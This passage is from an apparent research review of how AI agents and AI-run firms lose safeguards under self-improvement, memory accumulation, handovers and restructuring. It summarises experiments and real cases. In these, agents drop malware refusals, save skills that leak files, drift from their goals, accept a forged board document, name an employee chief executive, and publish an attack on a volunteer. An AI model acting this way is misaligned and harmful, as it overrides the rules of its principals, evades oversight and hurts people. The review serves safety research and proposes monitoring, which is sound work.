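Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies, and none fully undid the damage. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the ensemble step to avoid unsafe solutions. For memory, they told the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently. For self-training, they gave the 7-billion-parameter model safety training on 1,000 examples.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
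|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Memory of software work | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory of customer ratings | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Model weights | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |

The memory instruction did not reduce the coding agent's performance. It still solved 60% of its software problems. A prompt also helped agents reject outside software with hidden malicious code. Qwen3-235B refused to adopt such software 7.3% of the time without the prompt, and 69% of the time when told to assess the software's safety.

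The workflow remedy has another weakness in a firm that keeps restructuring itself. People could add the safety sentence only after finding the step that caused the trouble. The next round of optimization might remove that step or create another like it, and someone would then have to find the new weak point.

### Later tests, including some that found little drift

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced. Later studies of newer models identify narrower conditions under which self-improvement does harm.

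*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. Each model then answered three rounds of related requests, and each response went into the memory. On question-answering tasks, the average share of unsafe responses was 76% in the first round and 75% in the third, so accumulating responses did not by itself make the models less safe. On tasks with tools, the share rose from 76% to 84%. But two models that did the tool tasks without memory showed a similar rise, so the later requests were probably just harder.

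Biased feedback made the agents less safe. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, unsafe responses in the third round reached 86% on questions and 90% on tool tasks. GPT-5's unsafe responses on questions rose from 59% to 78%. This fits the refund case, where the agent's conduct changed after a customer rewarded a bad decision. However, the misleading entries had already caused most models to respond unsafely in the first round, so there was little room for them to get worse.

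Xie and colleagues also compared remedies. A safety prompt cut first-round unsafe answers to questions from 76% to 56% but barely helped on tool tasks. Letting the agent correct its own memory worked better, particularly on questions, where it could also search the web. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this cut first-round unsafe answers from 67% to 19%. The correction slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since unsafe answers rose to 30% by the third round under biased feedback.

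In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at skills, written procedures that an agent saves for later use. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard setup. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent leaks the files again. The study tested 21 combinations of agent program and learning method, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, then did three ordinary tasks in a new session that kept only its saved skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

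When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. SE-Agent lost almost half its refusals after ordinary software work, but that result measured its willingness to help people who asked for malware, while Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would do harm when nobody had requested it. Ordinary experience may therefore weaken an agent's refusals without making it harmful in its normal work. The evidence for this is not uniform. In a separate test of two combinations, harm was already 16% before any malicious task. It rose to 35% after three malicious tasks and 41% after nine, so most of the increase came with the first three.

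The proposed remedy checks each skill twice. A reviewing model removes unsafe passages when the agent saves the skill, and the system later retires skills that lead to harm. In tests on one agent program, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version, which also tried out each repaired skill on ordinary tasks before accepting it, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the tasks. For an AI-run firm, this suggests checking a lesson both when an agent records it and when another agent applies it.

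### Goals under competing pressure

Studies of goal drift test whether an agent keeps to its instructions during a long task while its design stays fixed, whereas in studies of self-improvement its memory or workflow changes. Arike and colleagues gave agents in a simulated trading firm one goal, such as profit, and then sent them news and messages that favored a competing goal, such as lower emissions. All the models they tested drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Drift seemed to come mainly from pattern-matching, a tendency to continue whatever the record so far contains.

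In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps of pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models showed little or no drift.

GPT-5 mini showed almost no drift in the trading test, but it did drift in a coding test. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on runs of 12 coding tasks. Each agent had an instruction file directing it to favor one value over another, while comments in the code favored the opposite. The pairs of values were utility and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. In one case, GPT-5 mini's instructions were to save time by skipping repeated security checks, and the comments were in favor of the checks. By the ninth task,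 the agent was breaking the instruction in every run.

Pressure in the reverse direction mostly failed. Agents instructed to run the repeated checks seldom dropped them, despite a claim in one comment that most teams had given them up because each took about 150 milliseconds. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception on privacy. Under pressure, it exported user records without removing names and other personal details, and it told the user so. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction unless the comments contained arguments against that instruction.

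These results fit the idea that training protects the values a developer chose better than it protects a firm's own commitments, such as reading every prescription twice. But the experiment did not test commitments of that kind. All three value pairs involved security or privacy, and the codebases were small, with constraints that forced a choice between two options.

### Drift inherited through a handover

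The newer models resisted pressure when they started fresh, but many did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave other models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from profit toward lower emissions. They kept the original instructions in place and let each model continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but among these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

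In a harder version, the agent had instructions to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled those steps and the next ten before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal within ten steps. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks, which they had been instructed to sell. An agent that takes over a drifted process in a firm might likewise follow the rules in its own work but leave the previous agent's mistakes in place.

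Every restructuring that reassigns work creates a handover of this kind. The new agent receives files, notes, half-finished tasks and examples of how its predecessor behaved. If it treats these as a guide to what the firm wants, drift can outlast the agent that started it. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of introducing drift into sound work. The share of the firm's work that has drifted will settle at about 2% if agents correct half of the drifted work they inherit, but at 50% if they correct only 1% of it. A firm could therefore drift badly even if its agents almost never drift on their own.

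Agents can fail to adopt authorized changes for the same reason. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. If the pharmacy's owner issued a new rule, some agents might keep following the habits in their own records.

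How well a model generally followed its instructions did not predict how well it resisted drift. When the system instructions and a user gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B usually followed the system instructions, yet it readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it reliably switched goals when the instructions changed. More explicit wording helped in one case, where GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when its instructions stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

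The handover effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had orders to put insured patients first and came under pressure to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The agents only had to sort a queue, a simpler task that may also have engaged different values. Each condition had only five runs in the emergency room and ten in the trading firm, where the main handover test also used a single drifted record. It is therefore unknown how often inherited drift would occur in real work.

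### What a handover note leaves out

Giving a new agent a short summary instead of the full record might keep it from inheriting drift, since models that started fresh did well, but the summary can lose the firm's rules. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied compaction, in which software condenses the older part of an agent's record to save space. Each test gave an agent a rule, then a long stretch of routine work, then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full record in view, but after one compaction they broke rules in 30% of cases.

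Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. The violation rate was 0% when it did and 38% when it did not. Length alone did not explain the failures, because GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when working from a long record that still contained it. GLM-5.1 also seemed immune to compaction at first because it wrote good summaries. On a set of five company rules, its violation rate was 7% when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a firm, an agent's conduct may therefore depend on which other agent wrote its handover note.

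The company rules covered matters such as spending limits and email to outsiders. They are closer to a firm's own commitments than malware refusals are, and they proved much more fragile. Compaction raised violations of company rules from 0% to 50%, but violations of general safety norms, such as protecting customers' personal data, rose by only 6 percentage points. Chen used short summaries, which made the problem worse. In a separate comparison, the violation rate was 7% when summaries were limited to 300 words and 28% when they were limited to 15.

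In the main tests, the remedy returned violations to 0% for all seven models. Software copied the rule word for word into the record after every compaction, using about 47 tokens. A firm could do the same at each handover by giving the new agent the exact text of its commitments from a reference copy, along with a short account of the current work. That would protect only what somebody had written down and marked as a rule, not unwritten norms such as the pharmacy's reporting of mistakes.

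These experiments cover much less change than an AI-run firm would go through. Most tested a single agent, and the handover tests passed work along only once. The service agent's 100 rounds were among the longest histories, but a firm that restructured itself ten times a day would make 100 changes in ten days.

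## Experiments and simulations with whole organizations of agents

Experiments on single agents leave out much of how a firm works, such as how agents divide work, message each other and approve each other's work. To test how much these things matter, Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an organization of agents running on the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026).

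### One agent against an organization of the same model

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. In each, the client's most profitable option resembled conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans and mentioned that lower-income households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue, because they often refinanced or paid late. The single agent received a list of the organization's roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing its proposal. The other two tasks were to develop a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

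Language models from several developers graded each proposal for its value to the client and gave it an "ethics score" for how well it fitted the constitution, the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. To score the software, the researchers ran it on new data. The news program scored well on business if its articles drew many views, and badly on ethics if many of them were misinformation. The hospital program scored well on business if it kept costs down, and badly on ethics if it missed cases of sepsis.

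On the loan task, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers and proposed programs to improve customers' finances instead. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and giving them loans with automatic offers to refinance. Shen, Zhu and colleagues give the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

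The next table shows the average change in each score when an organization did the work instead of a single agent. It covers Opus 4.1 and its successor Opus 4.5, released three months later.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | No significant difference from Opus 4.1 | No significant difference from Opus 4.1 |
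| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

To check the automated grades, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. They gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the organization's 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the automated graders. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

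Refusals explain only part of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. On the graders' original seven-point scale, the single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 points without them.

### How constraints and objections got lost

When agents split up a job, one can end up with a constraint and another with the work it should govern. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that listed "minimize spread of misinformation" as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that put the likeliest misinformation first. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. An auditor who read only the documentation would have found the right goal and could have missed the problem in the code.

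Consultancy agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from those who had gone along. Other objections led to more documentation but left the plan unchanged. In the loan case, for example, agents' ethical concerns led to a proposal to document the bank's business reasons so that it could defend itself to regulators.

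The pharmacy in the earlier example lost its independent check by merging two roles. Splitting a role carries a different risk, since it may leave no agent that sees both the constraint and the decision. Software teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, while a single agent scored about 0.95. A firm that keeps merging and splitting roles runs both risks.

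Review by colleagues did not reliably catch these failures. The coding agents needed a colleague's approval for their work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. In one run, an agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximized it. Its reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm for its own part of the program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. In the consultancy, agents trained to be helpful added warnings to a colleague's unethical plan instead of rejecting it. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which added review failed to close the gap, but the paper reports no results from them and leaves remedies to future work. The evidence on review therefore comes from transcripts, which show how reviewers failed but not how much a better review would help.

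Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating by other agents unless they are told to look for it and what kind to look for. It also reports that when an agent cheats and overstates its results, its work can look better to a reviewer while achieving less. If so, shortening a reviewer's prompt by cutting those instructions could remove most of the review's value, even though the review step remains in place.

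### Where the gap was small or absent

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between working alone and working in a team in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. Shen and colleagues suspect that its developer had trained it further to act safely as an agent, but they could not confirm this. On the news task, Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap remained. Organizations of Opus 4.5 agents also occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, about a car plant and an election. Rare failures can therefore occur even when the average gap is close to zero, and they matter a great deal to a firm that makes thousands of decisions.

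How an organization behaves depends heavily on its model. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed one similar to that of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organization, perhaps because OpenAI had not trained it on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-5 mini was often more effective alone, since its agents frequently failed to send emails or format them correctly.

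The organization's structure mattered much less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, different mixes of specialists and generalists, and flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke or random lines of communication. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both scores. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics clearly affected the ethics score.

These results suggest that restructuring an organization may be fairly harmless on average, and that changing what the prompts ask for is more dangerous. In a separate test, the researchers told every agent to ignore ethics. Single agents on the sepsis task still refused to send home patients whose lives were at risk, while organizations were more willing to cut costs. An optimizer that rewrites prompts might therefore meet less resistance from an organization than from a single agent.

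But the ethics score does not cover a firm's own safeguards, and structure could matter more for those because they depend on particular roles and routing. The 90 consultancies were also separate organizations with fixed structures, so the study cannot show what happens when one organization restructures and carries over its memory and unfinished work.

### Four simulated firms over fifty years

*Frontier Autolab* comes closer to following an organization through change. It took each of its four simulated firms, whose contrasting playbooks of lessons came up earlier, through nine eras between 1990 and 2040. In each era, three departments wrote memos based on a dated briefing, a critic called the Red Team attacked their proposals, and a board decided what the company should become. A judge then scored the decision and added lessons to the firm's playbook.

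| Firm | Model and arrangement | Lessons in the playbook | Changes of identity (out of 8) | Average score, 1990–2020 eras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, a new agent for each document | About 40, mostly on technology and markets | 8 | 60.0 |
| 2 | Luna 6, one agent playing every role | 9, on markets and buyers | 8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | Luna 6, one agent playing every role | 9, on buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 | 62.5 |
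| 4 | Luna 6, separate lasting agents for each department and the critic | 15, only on how to validate a plan | 3 | 66.0 |

The firms' charter required them to become the most important company each era could produce, even if that meant ending the current business, so a change of identity did not count as drift. A board that wanted to keep the old business had to argue for it. The fourth firm looks the most stable, but it may have been the least faithful to this goal, because it never built a product in fifty simulated years. In every era, its critic set numerical conditions for stopping a project, such as fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirming a problem. The board adopted all of these conditions and allowed only manual trials until a project passed.

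Even so, its validation procedure survived three changes of business, so a practice can outlast such changes if the firm's memory records it and a critic keeps insisting on it. This is weaker evidence about restructuring, because the departments, critic and board stayed the same in all nine eras. If the firm had been able to abolish its critic, it might have lost the procedure too.

The design cannot separate the effect of memory from that of the critic. The fourth firm was the only one whose critic kept its own running record, and also the only one whose playbook contained only procedure. The two were probably linked, because the judge wrote each lesson after seeing decisions that the critic had shaped. The fourth firm also differed in having separate agents for its departments. An experimenter could isolate the causes by giving procedural lessons to a firm without a critic and market lessons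 to a firm with one. The paper plans a version with no playbook and another with no critic, with five to ten runs of each, and predicts that removing the critic will lead to more changes of identity.

The scores are hard to trust because each firm's judge was the same model that played its members. In the fourth firm, the same agent wrote the board's decisions and scored them. The scoring rules also rewarded firms for avoiding hindsight and did not measure whether the company had reached a valuable market, so the firm that built nothing got the highest average. An AI-run firm whose agents grade their own restructurings could similarly come to mistake inaction for prudence.

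The four firms are also not independent. The three later firms probably had access to the first firm's records, and the second reused the first's company names for the first four eras. In addition, a human operator wrote one of the first firm's board decisions during a service outage. The contrast between eight changes of identity and three is therefore too weak to show that memory decides a firm's character, but it is a reason to run a controlled experiment.

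### Agents that choose a new role for every task

Structure can change much faster than it did in those firms. Dochkina ran about 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents under eight sets of coordination rules. In the most successful arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then either chose a role for itself or sat the task out. In these experiments, eight agents produced 5,006 role names and 64 agents produced 5,010. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents used 115 different roles. They made at most 160 choices, so at least 70% of the choices introduced a new name.

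These counts probably overstate how much the work changed, because agents can give the same duty two names, such as "security reviewer" and "security analyst". Roles turned over much less in other experiments, where agents built up skill profiles and received work that matched their skills. A firm can therefore slow this turnover by keeping records of who is good at what.

A firm has a commercial reason to allow this freedom. In a test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, those that chose their own roles in a fixed order scored 0.875 for quality, against 0.767 when one agent assigned the roles. Complete freedom worked badly because agents that all chose at once duplicated one another's roles. In an earlier comparison using a smaller model, they scored 0.50, against 0.64 with a coordinator and 0.72 with the fixed order. Weaker models can also do better with fixed roles, as GLM-5 did.

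Self-chosen roles are a problem for safety practices because an independent check happens only if some agent decides to do it. Agents in the pharmacy might look at a filled order, judge that nothing remained to be done, and sit out. But having agents work in a fixed sequence might also prevent some of the losses that Shen and colleagues saw, since later agents read everything earlier ones produced. Dochkina did not test either possibility.

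She did test sudden changes of membership in groups of 32 agents. Quality recovered within one round when she removed a random agent, removed the best-connected one or gave a quarter of the agents a different model. Her quality score covered accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. A firm could regain all four even if it had forgotten a promise or dropped a second check, so the result shows that output is robust but not whether commitments survive. Her proposal to leave decisions about the mission and values to humans is also untested.

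### Norms when members change

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether a norm survives when agents that do not share it arrive. Twelve agents played a game in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each agent ended the round with 16 tokens, but any one agent could earn more by holding back. After each round, the agents reported what others typically gave and what members ought to give.

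The researchers replaced four of the twelve agents at round 10 or round 20 with newcomers whose prompts set the proper contribution at half the prevailing level, then observed the group for five rounds. The gap between newcomers and old members almost disappeared when the replacement came at round 20, but some of it remained when the replacement came at round 10. Groups recovered best when agents could discuss their contributions beforehand.

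If newcomers adopt older norms more readily, a firm that keeps restructuring before its norms settle may never have a well-established one. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it compared two dates, used small, older models and left two-thirds of the members in place. The human experiments on norms described earlier were a harder test, because the researchers kept replacing members until none of the originals remained.

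Selection among agents can also remove a norm. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherited a slightly altered copy of an existing agent's prompt. When the market favored agents that used fewer tokens and so cost less to run, the population became cheaper but less accurate. In 8 of the 10 runs with this market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, compared with none of the 10 neutral runs. When the market favored accuracy, about five founding lines survived on average.

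The loss of founding lines matters because agents inherit whole prompts. Suppose one of the pharmacy's agents has a short prompt that is cheap to run and happens to lack the instruction to report mistakes. If the firm keeps copying its cheapest agents, that prompt may spread to every position, and the reporting norm will disappear even though following it added almost nothing to the firm's costs. The simulation tracked cost, accuracy and descent, so it did not test this directly.

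Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that compete for rewards, such as marketing agents that attract attention by posting misleading content. Misaligned agents exploited simple systems for punishing norm violations to gain an edge over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so. Systems designed to resist such exploitation remained effective in three simulated environments and with various mixes of agents, at similar or lower cost. This is the most encouraging result on norms because a firm could keep such a system as its agents changed. However, the agents in these simulations were rivals, and colleagues who share a goal may fail in other ways, such as by approving one another's work too readily.

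Changing the model behind an agent may disturb its conduct less than changing its memory. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped either the model or the stored state, such as memory, of agents in a running society. An agent's topics, style of expression and choice of medium followed the stored state, while its level of activity changed with either swap. The researchers swapped agents in only six positions in one society, and they measured communication, not adherence to norms. If norms also follow the stored state, a firm that keeps good records could preserve its norms when its provider updates the model, but it would preserve bad habits too.

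### An experiment that varies the rate of restructuring

None of these studies keeps an organization's charter fixed and varies how often the organization restructures itself. An experiment could do this with many copies of a simulated pharmacy, all starting with the same model, agents, memory and charter, and receiving the same 30,000 orders. The agents could edit anything except the charter. One group of pharmacies would never restructure, and the others would restructure every 1,000, 100 or 10 orders. Each proposed change would have to pass a test of the same size, because otherwise the pharmacies that restructure most often would also decide on the least evidence.

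Comparing the groups would help to separate several explanations that the existing studies leave mixed together.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All firms lose safeguards equally fast per order, including those that never restructure | Long operation or accumulated memory does the damage |
| Firms lose safeguards equally fast per restructuring | Each change carries its own risk, and only the number of changes matters |
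| Faster firms lose more per restructuring | Norms have too little time to settle, or repairs too little time to finish |
| Faster firms lose less per restructuring | Practice makes restructuring safer, or frequent changes are smaller |

The experimenters would also need to vary the source of the changes. In half of the firms, an optimizer would choose changes for cost and speed, and in the other half, a program would draw them at random from the same kinds of edit. If only the optimized firms lost their checks, selection would be the likely cause. If both groups did, random changes would be enough to explain the loss. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses a similar neutral design to study naming conventions, in which groups of 2 to 32 agents choose among made-up words and receive no reward for any of them. Further groups of firms could have a critic, a procedural playbook,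 both or neither, which would separate the two causes that *Frontier Autolab* could not separate.

The experimenters would test at regular intervals whether the firm still kept its commitments. They could offer to buy patient data, slip in misread prescriptions, make an agent commit an error to see whether the agent reported it, and announce a drug recall. They should run these tests on a copy of the firm and then delete the copy, because a test can change what it measures. When Muralidharan and colleagues asked agents about their expectations, average contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. The experimenters should also score the firm on what it did, such as whether a wrong package left the warehouse, and not rely on the firm's log or a judge running on the firm's own model.

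The number of test cases needed depends on how small a loss the experimenters want to detect. A handful of cases would be enough to detect a loss as large as the one from the pharmacy's merger. To distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one reliably, they would need about 200 misread prescriptions in each of the two tests they compare.

They would also need many firms, because repeated tests of one firm show only one history. If 20 firms each restructured 300 times and none lost its independent check, the risk of loss per change could still be as high as 3/6,000, or 0.05%, at the 95% confidence level. If each change carried that risk independently, a firm making ten changes a day would have a 16% chance of keeping the check for a year. If the 20 firms each restructured 3,000 times without a loss, the upper limit would fall to 0.005% per change, and the chance of keeping the check for a year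 would be at least 83%.

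## Observations of AI-run businesses in use

AI-run businesses with real customers show how much freedom owners give their agents to restructure, although they cannot be rerun for comparison as simulated firms can. As of late 2026, owners gave their agents little of this freedom. The best-documented AI-run businesses were a few vending machines, a shop and a café. All were experiments, and people made most of the known changes to their structure. Agents rewrote their own instructions mainly in hobby and research projects.

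### Project Vend, a reorganization by people

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put agents in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, built and stocked the shop. At first a single agent, Claudius, ran it using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits. Claudius lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost.

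Anthropic and Andon Labs then reorganized the business.

| Change | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A manager agent, Seymour Cash, that set targets and ruled on financial requests | To press for profit and stop careless discounts | Fewer discounts, but more refunds and store credits |
| A separate agent, Clothius, for custom merchandise | To meet demand for branded goods | Many profitable products, and Claudius could focus on food and drink |
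| A required check of price and delivery time before any quote | To replace guesses with research | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| Customer records, a web browser, and purchase costs shown in the inventory | To give Claudius the information a shopkeeper needs | Research tools helped with quotes |
| Newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 | To make the agents more capable | No separate measurement |

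Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People made all these changes, so the case shows the effect of restructuring by people rather than by the business itself. It is also hard to tell which change helped, because the phases overlapped, the models improved along the way, and the staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

The manager's effect on discipline was mixed. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund returns the whole price, so replacing discounts with refunds can lose money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop selling $10 items cuts its $2 discounts from 100 to 20 a week, saving $160. If refunds rise from 10 to 30 a week, that costs an extra $200. Anthropic suspected that the business became profitable despite its manager.

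In one message, Seymour required its own approval for all financial decisions. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. An auditor who checked only whether the approval step existed would have missed that Seymour approved most of these requests.

Anthropic attributes this to Seymour and Claudius running on the same model and so sharing its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When left alone overnight, the two sometimes drifted from business into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually reduced these with firmer prompts.

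The procedure for quotes worked better than the manager. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because checklists provide a kind of institutional memory, which agrees with Levitt and March's account of how organizations encode lessons in rules. But people wrote the procedure into the prompt and kept it there, so its success does not show that it would last under an optimizer that favored faster quotes.

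The agents sometimes tried to change the structure themselves, usually because somebody had talked them into it. Claudius offered a staff member a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and withdrew the offer when another staff member said Claudius had no authority to hire. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, then announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Seymour, the manager agent.

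Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for testing. The agents there accepted a forged board document that suspended Seymour's power of approval, and the goods became free again. In each of these cases, the agents still had instructions to make a profit, but they misjudged who could change the rules. A firm that constantly restructures itself would have to judge this correctly every time.

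### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs handed larger businesses to agents. One, Luna, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and another, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), each operation has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, Luna reported that it decided on suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, mostly without human approval. By this account, Luna could reorganize other people's work, but it had to ask a "Board" for new capabilities or repairs to broken tools and so could not extend its own powers. A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) saw Luna as less autonomous. He felt that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside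 an AI with a checklist.

The shop also had a rule that lapsed without anyone repealing it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

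The policy still existed, so the failure was in retrieving it. A human manager might also have put off a dismissal, and evidence from one shop is not enough to tell forgetting from leniency. But the problem was easy to fix once somebody outside the shop noticed it.

One commitment at the shop, the workers' terms of employment, does not depend on Luna's memory. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. These terms work like a protected rule because they are in contracts with a company that Luna does not control, so Luna cannot cancel them by changing a schedule or a prompt. At the café, people also catch mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and proposing to cook them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas warned that they would probably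 explode.

Neither business supports itself. By September, Luna had about $60,000 left of its initial $100,000. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model equaled or exceeded the takings. Andon Labs keeps both businesses open for research, so they cannot show which practices would survive if the businesses had to cover their own costs.

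More such businesses may follow, since Andon Labs opened a waiting list in September 2026 for Pion, the platform behind its shops, which it presents as an agent able to run any company. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, the company concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

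### Software for running agents as a company

Anyone can already set up the outline of an AI-run company with Paperclip, a free, open-source program that its website advertises for "zero-human companies". The user states a goal, hires agents for posts from chief executive to marketer, reviews the chief executive's strategy, sets budgets and starts the company. Agents from any provider can share one organization chart, so an owner could replace the model behind a post without changing the chart. Paperclip's GitHub page describes it more modestly, as an app for managing agents at work.

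How much these approval steps protect depends on which changes need approval. Suppose the owner of the pharmacy in the earlier example approves a monthly budget and a strategy of cutting the cost per order by 10%. Merging the filler and checker roles would save money, so neither approval would prevent it. The owner would need to require separate approval for changes to roles and checks, and would have to read the proposed changes.

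Other software has moved toward tighter control. OpenClaw turns a language model into an agent that users direct through ordinary messaging apps. It began largely as a tool for individuals, but *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes a version for teams with role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing. Product descriptions like these show which controls exist, but not how many companies run this way or how often owners approve requests as freely as Seymour did.

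### Agents that edit their own instructions

OpenClaw agents keep their standing instructions in a text file called SOUL.md, and the default version invites the agent to revise it. One such agent, MJ Rathbun, offered code to the plotting library matplotlib. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent's account published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. He investigated on his blog, The Shamblog, where *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the agent's instruction file and a statement from its anonymous operator.

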